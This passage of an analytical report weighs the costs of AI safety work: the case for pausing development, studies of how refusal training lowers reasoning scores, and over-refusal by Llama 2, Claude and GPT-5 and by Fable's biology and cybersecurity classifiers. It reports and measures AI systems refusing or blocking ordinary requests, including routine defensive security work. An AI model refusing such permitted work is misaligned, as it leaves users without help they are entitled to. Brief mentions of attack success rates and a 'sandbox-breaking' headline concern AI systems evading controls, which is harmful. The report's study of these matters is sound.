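Some critics think a company should stop even if nobody else does. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that the companies aren't in a prisoner's dilemma because the situation is now so dangerous that continuing is irrational for everyone. This corresponds to the high-danger case above, where r is greater than c + g. He adds that one company stopping makes it easier for others to stop. When Mowshowitz quoted Irving in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he didn't yet agree, but he was much less sure of his own position than he had been two weeks earlier.

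Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that people working to scale up AI "are doing something wrong". On this view, a rival's willingness to do something dangerous is no excuse for doing it too. Lifland, who also works there, favours stopping AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China kept racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

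In a letter to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted their companies' earlier pledges to stop or pause if they couldn't manage the dangers, and told them to "stand by your words". Meta had pledged in 2025 to stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that it couldn't reduce, and the passage Sanders quoted made no exception for competition.

Anthropic responds that a pause by one company would change which company leads without giving society a better way to make decisions. Yet Amodei has written that he thinks AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not make that promise depend on what rivals do. He and Irving may therefore disagree more about how dangerous the technology is than about the logic of competition.

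Better evidence could narrow the dispute. Companies could publish how many customers they lost during a delay and where those customers went, which would give an estimate of g. Evaluators with access to several companies could compare their training schedules before and after a rival's pause to see whether they slowed down, sped up or ignored it. The most useful evidence would come from a long, costly delay that a leading company announced in advance, without an accident forcing it. A narrow antitrust exemption would also help, because if companies were allowed to agree on limits and still didn't, that would show the law hadn't been the main thing stopping them.

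## Does safety training make models less capable?

These views depend partly on whether teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it worse at other tasks. Company researchers have mostly found little or no loss in large models, as Bai and colleagues did at Anthropic in 2022 and OpenAI did with GPT-4's exam scores in 2023. University researchers who study reasoning models have often found much larger losses. In the best-known case, safety training reduced a model's average score by almost half.

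### The "Safety Tax" experiment

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from Alibaba's Qwen-32B-Instruct. They trained separate copies of it on two datasets. For each, they used 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers and went through them five times. In DirectRefusal, which they compiled themselves, every answer gives the same short reasoning and a flat refusal. In SafeChain, an earlier dataset, the answers include long reasoning written by a DeepSeek model.

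They measured reasoning with AIME 2024 (30 competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). To measure harmfulness, they asked each model 1,000 dangerous questions and had another model count the harmful answers. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
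| s1.1-32B, the reasoning model | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

The average in the last row is (13.33 + 35.35 + 48.80) ÷ 3 = 32.49, so the tax is 63.40 − 32.49 = 30.91 points. After refusal training, the model solved 4 of the 30 AIME problems, down from 12, and its harmful answers fell from 604 in 1,000 to 8. It also reasoned worse than the original Qwen model, so the refusal training took away more reasoning ability than the reasoning training had added. The refusal training lasted ten minutes on eight chips, which makes this a tiny development tax, in Leike's terms, but a very large performance tax.

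Training on SafeChain reduced reasoning accuracy less, by about 7 points, but it only halved the rate of harmful answers. Some of that loss could be chance, since the drop on AIME amounts to three problems, but scores fell on all three tests. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, measuring ability with GPQA alone. DirectRefusal training lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain training lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only 1 point, but it reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO, lost 8 points after SafeChain training and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

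Before its safety training, s1.1-32B had learned to reason by imitating written solutions, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn mathematics or programming without becoming less safe if they are instead trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) found a less consistent pattern in OLMo 3, an open model. A version trained on mathematics in this way gave unsafe answers less often than the base model on one safety test (35.1% against 39.0%) and more often on another (39.2% against 35.4%).

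### The form of the safety data

The form of the refusal examples seems to matter a lot. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) tested this on four models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which Huang and colleagues had used. They trained each model on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests and 100 answers to harmless ones, varying only the kind of reasoning in the safe responses.

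The DeepSeek model averaged 73.5% on mathematics and programming before safety training. After training on five kinds of safety data that included some reasoning, it averaged between 73.0% and 75.6%. After training on data that contained a fixed refusal and no reasoning, it averaged 54.4%. The data without reasoning also improved safety less, reducing the success rate of attacks from 52.0% to 26.7%, while data with short passages of reasoning reduced it to 1.3%. One plausible explanation is that a model trained on examples without reasoning learns to stop reasoning, even on problems that need it.

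Results from the other three models complicate this explanation. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost no capability when trained on refusals without reasoning, but it became no safer. Qwen3-14B lost 13 points after training on the same data, nearly all in programming. A Llama-based model lost 4 to 5 points with the two datasets that made it safest, both of which included reasoning. Good data can therefore remove most of the loss in some models, but not in every one.

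### How much loss the newer methods leave

Xie, Huang and colleagues suspected that the damage comes from training a model on text unlike its own (*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). They had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words before training, and kept the original wording if the new version rambled or commented on the instructions. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples cut the average score of s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' model, from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rewritten examples, it scored 48.7%.

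The rewriting removed about three-quarters of the loss, leaving 9.1 points. It also lowered the average safety score slightly, from 99.5% to 96.3%. With two other safety datasets, the remaining losses were 13.7 and 15.5 points. Reasoning improved as Xie and colleagues raised the share of rewritten examples, which supports their explanation.

The scores may partly reflect the test conditions. The limit was 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. On one broad knowledge test, the reasoning model scored 28.7% before any safety training, half the score of an ordinary Qwen model of similar size. It may have run out of tokens before finishing its answers.

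Developers may also be able to use much less safety training. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to train a model to refuse harmful requests effectively, perhaps because it could already distinguish them from harmless ones. Latif and colleagues made a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model safer with 30 training prompts, and report that it largely kept its accuracy in mathematics.

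Sun and colleagues, who defined the alignment tax as a subtraction of scores, changed the training procedure instead of the data. At each step, training calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors. The researchers calculate one gradient from safety data and others from small samples of general tasks. They then remove the part of the safety gradient that lies along the general-task directions. For a single direction u, scaled to length 1, the formula is:

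new gradient = g − (g · u)u

Suppose a model has only two weights, with a safety gradient g of (3, 4) and a general-task direction u of (1, 0). The overlap g · u is 3, so the new gradient is (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). The model still learns from the safety data, but only through the second weight, which the general task doesn't depend on.

This method protects abilities only approximately, because the directions shift as the weights change, and it covers only the abilities in the samples, which for Sun and colleagues were helpfulness and truthfulness. They report an "average gain" that combines safety and ability, which hides the remaining performance tax. On their six tests of qualities other than safety, such as knowledge, following instructions and robustness, Qwen2.5-7B loses an average of 5.1 points after ordinary safety training and 1.9 points with the new method. For Llama3.1-8B,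 the loss falls from 6.3 points to 1.4. In a simpler version of the training, the method took 61% longer than plain safety training, so it reduces the performance tax but adds a development tax.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a related method that restricts safety training to changes that don't affect how the model handles general text. According to Young, the method lowers scores by less than 1% on most benchmarks, with mathematics and programming as exceptions.

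Another approach, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that this makes reasoning models about as safe as training all the weights does, while keeping their reasoning close to its original level. But when Sun and colleagues used LoRA for their full two-stage training of Llama3.1-8B, the model's score for following instructions fell from 67.3% to 16.8%.

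The smallest losses come from reinforcement learning. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for assessing the safety of a request in its reasoning, avoiding harmful content, giving an answer that matches its reasoning, and offering useful advice when it refuses. The paper calls these rewards "verifiable", although another language model, GPT-4o, does the grading. The method also trains on mathematics, programming and general questions at the same time, and adjusts the safety gradient whenever it conflicts with the reasoning gradient.

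The table compares each model's average ability score before safety training, after ordinary safety training, and after the new method. A negative loss means the score rose. The three studies used different tests, so scores cannot be compared across them.

| Method and model | Before | Ordinary safety training | New method | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten DirectRefusal data, s1.1-7B | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 9.1 |
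| Gradient projection, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 | 1.9 |
| Gradient projection, Llama3.1-8B | 49.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 | 1.4 |
| SAVeR², 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9 | 44.2 | 47.4 | −1.5 |
| SAVeR², 7 billion parameters | 65.5 | 61.7 | 64.8 | 0.7 |
| SAVeR², 14 billion parameters | 73.3 | 72.5 | 73.8 | −0.5 |

The SAVeR² figures understate how much safety training reduced the models' abilities. Practice in mathematics and programming can raise scores by itself, so a fairer baseline would be a model that had the same practice but no safety training. The averages also hide some larger changes, such as the 7-billion-parameter model's 6-point drop on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. None of the ability tests measures unnecessary refusals. In a separate comparison, the SAVeR² model refused 22% of harmless requests that looked risky, compared with 5% for the model without safety training.

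### Young's theory and the effect of size

According to Young's theory, some loss will survive any improvement in method. In simplified form, the tax rate, which measures how far safety overlaps with other abilities, is:

tax rate ≈ τ₀ + m/d

The first part, τ₀, comes from the structure of the data. For instance, persuasive writing and manipulation both depend on understanding what a reader believes and feels. If a model uses the same internal features for both, making it less manipulative will also make it less persuasive, and making the model larger won't prevent this.

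The second part of the tax rate comes from crowding. A model has to represent more features than it has internal dimensions, so unrelated features overlap by chance. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so m unrelated abilities add about m/d to the rate. If the first part, τ₀, is 0.04 and a model has 400 such abilities, the rate is 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14 with 4,000 dimensions and 0.04 + 0.025 = 0.065 with 16,000. The rate never falls below 0.04, however large the model gets.

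The theory assumes that abilities correspond to straight directions in the model, that unrelated abilities point in random directions, and that safety training changes the model only slightly. Larger models have a lower tax only if the number of unrelated abilities (m) grows more slowly than the number of dimensions (d). If both double, m/d stays the same and size doesn't help. The theory covers a model's average behaviour, and Young expects the tax to be higher for safety that withstands deliberate attacks.

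The theory fits Bai and colleagues' finding that large models lose less capability from safety training, but Young doesn't count agreement with earlier results as evidence and proposes a new test. Researchers would measure the loss on each task in models of several sizes. If the loss falls with size, the overlap is accidental and scaling will help, but if it levels off, the trade-off is fundamental.

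Published scores allow a rough test of the theory that larger models lose less capability in safety training, and the results are mixed. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen models of three sizes with two common methods. With direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, the loss in instruction-following shrank as the theory predicts, from 6.5 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.2 at 3 billion and 1.1 at 7 billion. With the other method, in which the model imitates good answers, the losses at the same sizes were 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points.

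The SAVeR² experiments cover a much wider range of model sizes, up to DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters. On MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 1.4 points, the 7-billion one gained 1.8, the 14-billion one lost 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.3, so the losses did not shrink steadily with size. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training on refusals without reasoning lowered the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score by 19 points and did not lower the 7-billion one's, although the smaller model also became no safer. Larger models may well lose less capability from safety training, but in these studies the choice of data and training method often mattered more.

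### Why academic and company results differ

Academic experiments often add safety training at the end, using only safety data. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) compared training sets with different shares of safety data. It treated a 15% share as closer to how companies train their products, and expected a set made up entirely of safety data to impair general performance. Huang and colleagues used only safety data and described their procedure as a simplified version of DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek had written that the last stage of its training improved harmlessness while "simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities".

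Sun and colleagues tested mixing by adding 10,000 general examples to 10,000 safety examples. This cut the average capability loss from 5.1 to 2.9 points for Qwen and from 6.3 to 1.3 for Llama. But it also weakened the safety training. Qwen's score for resisting harmful requests on StrongREJECT fell from 95.5% to 73.2%, and Llama's from 99.9% to 75.7%. Mixing therefore explains part of the gap, but a company that reports a small loss from mixed data may also have gained less safety.

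*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested adding a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model trains on safety problems and general problems together. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the success rate of attacks fell from 25.4% to 4.9%, and the average ability score rose from 70.3% to 77.1%. The models mostly stayed safe when later training included no safety data, so developers might not need much safety training at the end. The higher ability score is weaker evidence that safety training itself makes models more capable, because the new stage also taught general reasoning and the comparison is with a base model.

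Making a model safe from the start of training takes more than removing dangerous text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that models trained only on the safest part of the data were easier to attack than models trained on all of it, probably because their training data contained no unsafe patterns.

Companies and academics also tend to use different baselines. Huang and colleagues' SafeChain model scored 7.1 points below the reasoning model it came from, but 15.6 points above the Qwen model from which that reasoning model was built. A company that compares a finished product with its raw pretrained model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's exams, makes the second kind of comparison. Academics usually start with a model that already follows instructions or reasons well, so their figures exclude the gains from that earlier training.

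The measured loss of capability depends on the benchmark. When Sun and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B ordinary safety training, its score fell by 1.4 points on MMLU but by 12.4 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. A developer that published only the MMLU result could truthfully call the loss small. Small differences may also be noise. One review cited in *EvalSafetyGap* found that only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

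Both groups also have incentives that could widen the gap. A paper attracts more attention if it finds a serious problem, and a new remedy looks better next to a severe loss. Xie and colleagues, for example, measured their 30.2-point improvement from a model that had fallen to 18.5%. A company launching a product wants to report that nothing important got worse. It can also discard a training run that damages the model and try again. The published loss is then small, and the cost of the extra training appears in the development budget. None of these studies tests how much incentives affect the published figures. The two groups also overlap, since employees of Huawei, Amazon and Alibaba helped write some of the academic papers.

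Size and secrecy are the hardest explanations to test, because most of these experiments use open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and outsiders can't retrain the leading companies' models. SAVeR² trained a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, but its main results for that model include only one test of general ability. On present evidence, the largest losses in academic studies reflect crude training methods more than safety training in general. The better methods still usually lower scores by a point or more on some tests, and an earlier survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, also concluded that remedies reduce the loss of capability without quite eliminating it.

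### An experiment that would settle it

A company could settle most of this question by training the same frontier model twice, with and without safety data, and letting outsiders test both versions. Both would need the same pretraining, helpfulness and reasoning training, and amount of computing.

The company would have to decide what, if anything, replaces the safety data. If it replaces the data with nothing, the experiment measures what safety training does to the model. If it adds more programming or mathematics examples instead, the experiment also measures what the company could have achieved by putting the same effort into those subjects. Both results are useful, but a company shouldn't present one as the other.

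Outside evaluators should choose the tests after training ends, so that nobody can tune the models to them. The tests should cover difficult reasoning, instruction-following, calibration and harmless requests on sensitive subjects. They should also measure safety, because otherwise a method that preserves capabilities but doesn't make the model safer would look like a success.

Detecting a small tax takes a lot of questions. If both models answer about 75% correctly and each gets its own random sample of n questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is:

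√(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ n)

Evaluators would need about 15,000 questions for each model to make a one-point difference twice its standard error. Giving both models the same questions would reduce that number, but a company would still have to repeat the training several times, since two runs with identical data can produce different scores.

The model without safety training would be dangerous to release, so evaluators would have to work inside the company, with the kind of access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September. OpenAI could start by publishing scores for the helpful-only model to which it applies deliberative alignment. Testing the effect of safety data added during pretraining would cost far more, because the company would have to pretrain the model twice.

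University researchers can study how safety training affects capability without a company's agreement, because the developers of OLMo 3 have published its training recipe. Latif and colleagues have measured the safety of its successive stages. But the existing versions differ in both data and objectives, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of safety training. Researchers could instead repeat the post-training with only the safety data removed. That would test the roles of timing, data and baselines on a 7-billion-parameter model, but it wouldn't show whether a frontier model would lose as much capability.

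## Refused requests and changes to product rules

Over-refusal is the safety cost that users complain about most directly, because anyone can tell when a chatbot won't answer an ordinary question, while few customers notice when a model's benchmark score falls by a point. Since 2023, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have each released a cautious model, heard that it refused too much, and made it or its successor refuse less.

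### How over-refusal is measured

Researchers usually give a model harmless requests that sound dangerous and count the refusals:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests made

XSTest, one of the tests OpenAI used for o1, has 250 safe requests that can sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also has 200 unsafe requests, so a model can't do well simply by answering everything.

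Companies often report the share of real traffic that their safeguards block, but that share includes correct blocks as well as false alarms. When misuse is rare, most blocks can be false alarms. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

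The reported block rate also depends on whether a company counts requests or sessions. If a classifier blocks 0.1% of requests at random, a session of 50 requests has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9% chance of at least one block. The company could describe the same safeguard as affecting one request in a thousand or about one session in twenty.

An average over all traffic can also hide a high rate in one profession. In this invented example, a company's safeguards send some sessions to a weaker model:

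| Users | Sessions | Share rerouted | Sessions rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 |
| Security staff | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |
| Everyone else | 970,000 | 1% | 9,700 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 3.0% | 29,700 |

The company can truthfully say that its safeguards affect only 3% of sessions, although they affect 80% of the biologists' sessions. If it removed every false alarm for everyone else, the overall figure would fall to 2%, but the biologists' figure would stay at 80%.

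### Llama 2 and Claude 2.1

Meta's researchers documented the problem when they released Llama 2, an open model, in July 2023. They trained versions of the model with increasing amounts of safety data (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Even the version with the most safety data refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. But it refused a much larger share of 210 borderline requests, such as one for the recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack, because it reacted to words like "bomb", "kill" and "crack".

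Llama 2 refused some harmless requests because of its default system prompt, a hidden set of instructions that told the model to be safe. Users complained, and within three weeks Meta recommended removing the prompt to reduce false refusals. Using their XSTest benchmark, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless requests with the prompt and 14% without it. It still refused nearly all the unsafe requests without the prompt, so on this test the change made the model more useful with little loss of safety.

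When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, it said that better post-training had substantially reduced false refusals. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) supports the claim. On 1,000 harmless requests chosen because several leading models had refused them, the refusal rate fell from 96% for the largest Llama 2 model to 38% for the largest Llama 3 model. But Llama 3 also answered more of the toxic requests in the study. Across the models tested, those that refused more of the toxic requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

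Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude 2.1, released in November 2023. Users shared an exchange in which it declined to explain how to kill Python processes. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it conceded that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily because they misunderstood the context. It reported that refusals of XSTest's harmless requests had fallen from 35% with Claude 2.1 to 9% with Claude 3 Opus. On OR-Bench's harder set, refusals fell only from nearly 100% to 91%. Claude 3 was much better at recognising obviously harmless requests, but a customer with an unusual job might have seen little difference.

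### Partial answers in GPT-5

OpenAI changed what it was training its models to do. A model trained to refuse has to guess the user's intent and then either help fully or not at all. This works badly for dual-use questions, whose answers can be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Someone asking how much current it takes to ignite a firework could be preparing a display or a bomb.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", which judge the answer instead of the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the training reward as a product:

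reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. In an invented example, a detailed but dangerous answer gets 0.9 × 0 = 0, a flat refusal gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and general advice without the dangerous details gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The model therefore learns to give the partial answer.

In one controlled comparison, OpenAI tested two models that differed only in whether they were trained on safe completions. The one trained on them was safer and more helpful on dual-use questions, and its mistakes were less severe. This is better evidence than a comparison of two products, although OpenAI ran the tests itself.

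An outside test was less encouraging. In *The Illusion of AI Safety* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-5 and its predecessor GPT-4o. It judged 53% of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. The difference is about 11 answers and could be due to chance. The group also tested the models through OpenAI's service for developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections, and the two models differ in many ways besides how they refuse requests.

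### ChatGPT's restrictions

OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's handling of emotional distress in the autumn of 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. On October 14, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said OpenAI had since mitigated the serious problems and could relax the restrictions in most cases. He also promised erotica for verified adults in December, but OpenAI did not release it that month.

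Altman's post gave no figures for the cost or for the improvement. Two weeks later, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 had met the company's standards in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the August version. The updated model was better by OpenAI's measure, but the result doesn't show what effect relaxing the rules had.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. A small percentage can therefore represent many people, whether a safeguard protects or obstructs them.

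### Fable's biology and cybersecurity blocks

Anthropic accepted a high rate of false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its classifiers have a "safety margin", meaning that they deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any previous launch. Biologists were affected most, because the classifiers blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it improved the safeguards.

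Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the average at fewer than 5% of sessions. CovertSwarm, which tests clients' security, accepts in *Claude Fable 5* that a general office worker would barely notice this, but adds that for security work "that 5% is the job". Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. These are all defensive tasks.

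Mike Famulare, a researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable switched to the weaker model at the start of nearly every session on his account. In one of these sessions he had typed only "hello", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, so something other than his request must have set off the classifier. The Register put Claude's users at 18 to 30 million, so a fault affecting 1% of them would reach at least 180,000 people.

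These users knew about the switch because Anthropic notifies people when it reroutes a request. But it did not notify users of its limits on advanced AI development work, described above, and Fortune (2026) reports a backlash from researchers and developers who found out. Users can't report mistaken restrictions they don't know about, so hidden limits also make over-refusal harder to measure.

Anthropic adjusted the visible safeguards several times over the next five months:

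| 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| July | New cybersecurity classifier | More false alarms in routine coding |
| August | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology requests rerouted |
| September | Fable 5.1, which may search for software flaws | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

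The July change made over-refusal worse. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws, and the US government had responded with export controls. Anthropic blocked the technique, even though it found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and regarded finding them as routine defensive work.

To fix the biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless subjects in more detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained it. People asking about lab results or studying for a biology course benefited most from the 85% reduction. Working biologists may have gained little, because the model still rerouted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

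The September figure combines fewer classifier errors with a change in what the rules allow. The introduction to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes it as 60% fewer false positives, while the detailed section describes it as 60% fewer interventions. Part of the drop came from allowing the model to search for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 had been meant to block, so that part was not a reduction in false positives.

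*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the November figures, which come from early testing. Blocks fell by about 55% overall. If biology and cybersecurity account for all blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's were for cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Combined with the August update, the biology figures imply that biology blocks are down to about 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.6), though Anthropic may not have measured the same mix of products each time.

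This report has no such figures for the current GPT and Gemini models. A fair comparison would require running the same professional requests through all three companies' products with their normal safeguards on.

### Checking the user instead of the request

A classifier's only input is the conversation, and a penetration tester (someone paid to break into a client's systems to find weaknesses) may type exactly what a criminal would. Trusted-access programmes deal with this by vetting the user. Anthropic has one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, which give approved organisations access to Claude Mythos with looser safeguards in their field. Anthropic developed the life sciences programme with the US government, and it leaves the other safeguards in place.

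Vetted users don't pay extra. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same prices that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives for Fable. Users do, however, spend time applying and waiting. In August, Anthropic had enrolled its first life scientists but told other biology and chemistry researchers that they would be limited to its Opus models for now. In September, Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of American organisations. By November, security teams and life sciences researchers could apply for Mythos 5.2.

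Any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos without the vetting for one common task, scanning its code for flaws. It does so through a separate product, Claude Security, which suggests repairs for people to review. Anthropic can allow this more widely because the customer gets a specific service instead of open-ended access to the model.

OpenAI introduced a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Such programmes should reduce over-refusal most in the professions where it is most common, which small improvements to a classifier may never do. But they favour established organisations, because a freelance tester or a student may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate. A criminal who steals an approved account also gets its looser safeguards.

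### Data retention and lost sales

Fable 5's 30-day data retention was unrelated to refusals. Many businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic deleted their data immediately, but Anthropic would not extend these to Fable or Mythos. According to Anthropic's support pages, customers who wouldn't accept this could keep using its older models.

The data retention requirement put off customers. Anthropic acknowledged in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that retained their data. A business that adds a company to store sensitive data may have to notify clients and rewrite contracts, and some rules restrict who may see legal or drug-safety records. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (The Stack and Willing, 2026) also reported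 objections from businesses.

It is less clear how much revenue Anthropic lost. Mowshowitz lists the retention rule among several possible reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter, when revenue still rose 45% to $16.8 billion. The others include users' dislike of recent Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and the time of year. A bank that stayed with Opus because of the rule would still have been paying Anthropic, so the company would have lost only the extra revenue from Fable.

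The safety argument for retention is sound in principle. An attacker can divide a cyberattack into innocent-looking requests and spread them over many sessions and accounts, and a system that deletes each conversation immediately can't connect them. Stored records can also reveal that someone is using a customer's stolen password. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee viewed it. But it hasn't said how many attacks it caught only because it had kept the records. That number would show how much safety it gained in return for the lost sales.

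In September, Anthropic announced a replacement, which it developed with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of misuse, and the customer's staff review anything suspicious. The system is free, but customers pay for the storage. This could preserve most of the benefit with less loss of privacy. But it relies on customers to investigate problems in their own accounts, and some may be less thorough than Anthropic would be.

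The timing is harder to defend on safety grounds. Anthropic removed the old safeguard for eligible customers before the new one was ready, letting them use Fable with zero retention. The new system was due to roll out in phases from later in the autumn. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that effective detection "requires storing data for a meaningful period of time". The retention rule still applies to everyone else, and Anthropic says that zero retention needs its express authorisation.

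### Better aim or weaker protection?

Companies may have corrected poorly targeted safeguards, or they may have weakened safeguards because users disliked them. Refusal counts alone can't show which happened, because refusals would fall in either case. If the targeting improved, models should refuse fewer harmless requests without helping with more harmful ones.

Llama 2's system prompt and GPT-5's controlled comparison pass this test, at least on the questions the companies and researchers chose. Fable's record is mixed. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but Pogorelec's report gives a number only for the drop in blocks. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The instructions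 Anthropic adds on its own chat service reduced the problem. The finding on harmful requests concerns the model's own training, so the classifiers could still have stopped the most dangerous ones.

Rerouting can also reduce safety. paddo points out that in Anthropic's attack tests of the 5.1 release, every successful attack worked against the weaker model that takes over when the safeguards intervene. A false alarm can therefore leave a customer with a model that is less capable and easier to attack, so reducing false alarms would make that customer safer.

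The pressure on companies is uneven, because they hear complaints from people whose requests are refused but rarely hear from the people a safeguard protects, who usually never find out. This is a reason for caution about a company's claim that it has relaxed a rule safely. Commercial pressure doesn't always prevail. Anthropic made Fable stricter in July despite knowing that customers would be annoyed, though it did so under government pressure, after losing the ability to sell the model at all.

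Anthropic accepted some risk in return for usefulness when it allowed Fable 5.1 to search for software flaws. This was probably reasonable, because defenders need to find flaws before they can repair them, and Anthropic still blocked the model from writing code to exploit them. OpenAI's loosening of ChatGPT's rules is the hardest of these changes to judge, because Altman announced it before OpenAI had published its evidence, and the people most at risk from a mistake were a tiny share of the users who would enjoy the looser rules.

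## Decisions to release, delay or withhold models

Deciding whether and when to release a model is a bigger choice than loosening a safeguard on a product people already use, and it comes earlier. To find out whether beliefs about safety costs changed such decisions, it helps to check in each case the reason the company gave, any evidence from the time that someone weighed those costs, other possible explanations (scarce computing power, an unfinished product, publicity or government pressure), and the outcome.

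By this test, cost was decisive if the company would probably have chosen differently had it expected safety work or delay to cost little. It was contributory if the people deciding weighed it but it didn't determine the decision. Otherwise its influence is unproven, which doesn't mean the company's stated reason was false.

### Earlier cases, 2022 to 2025

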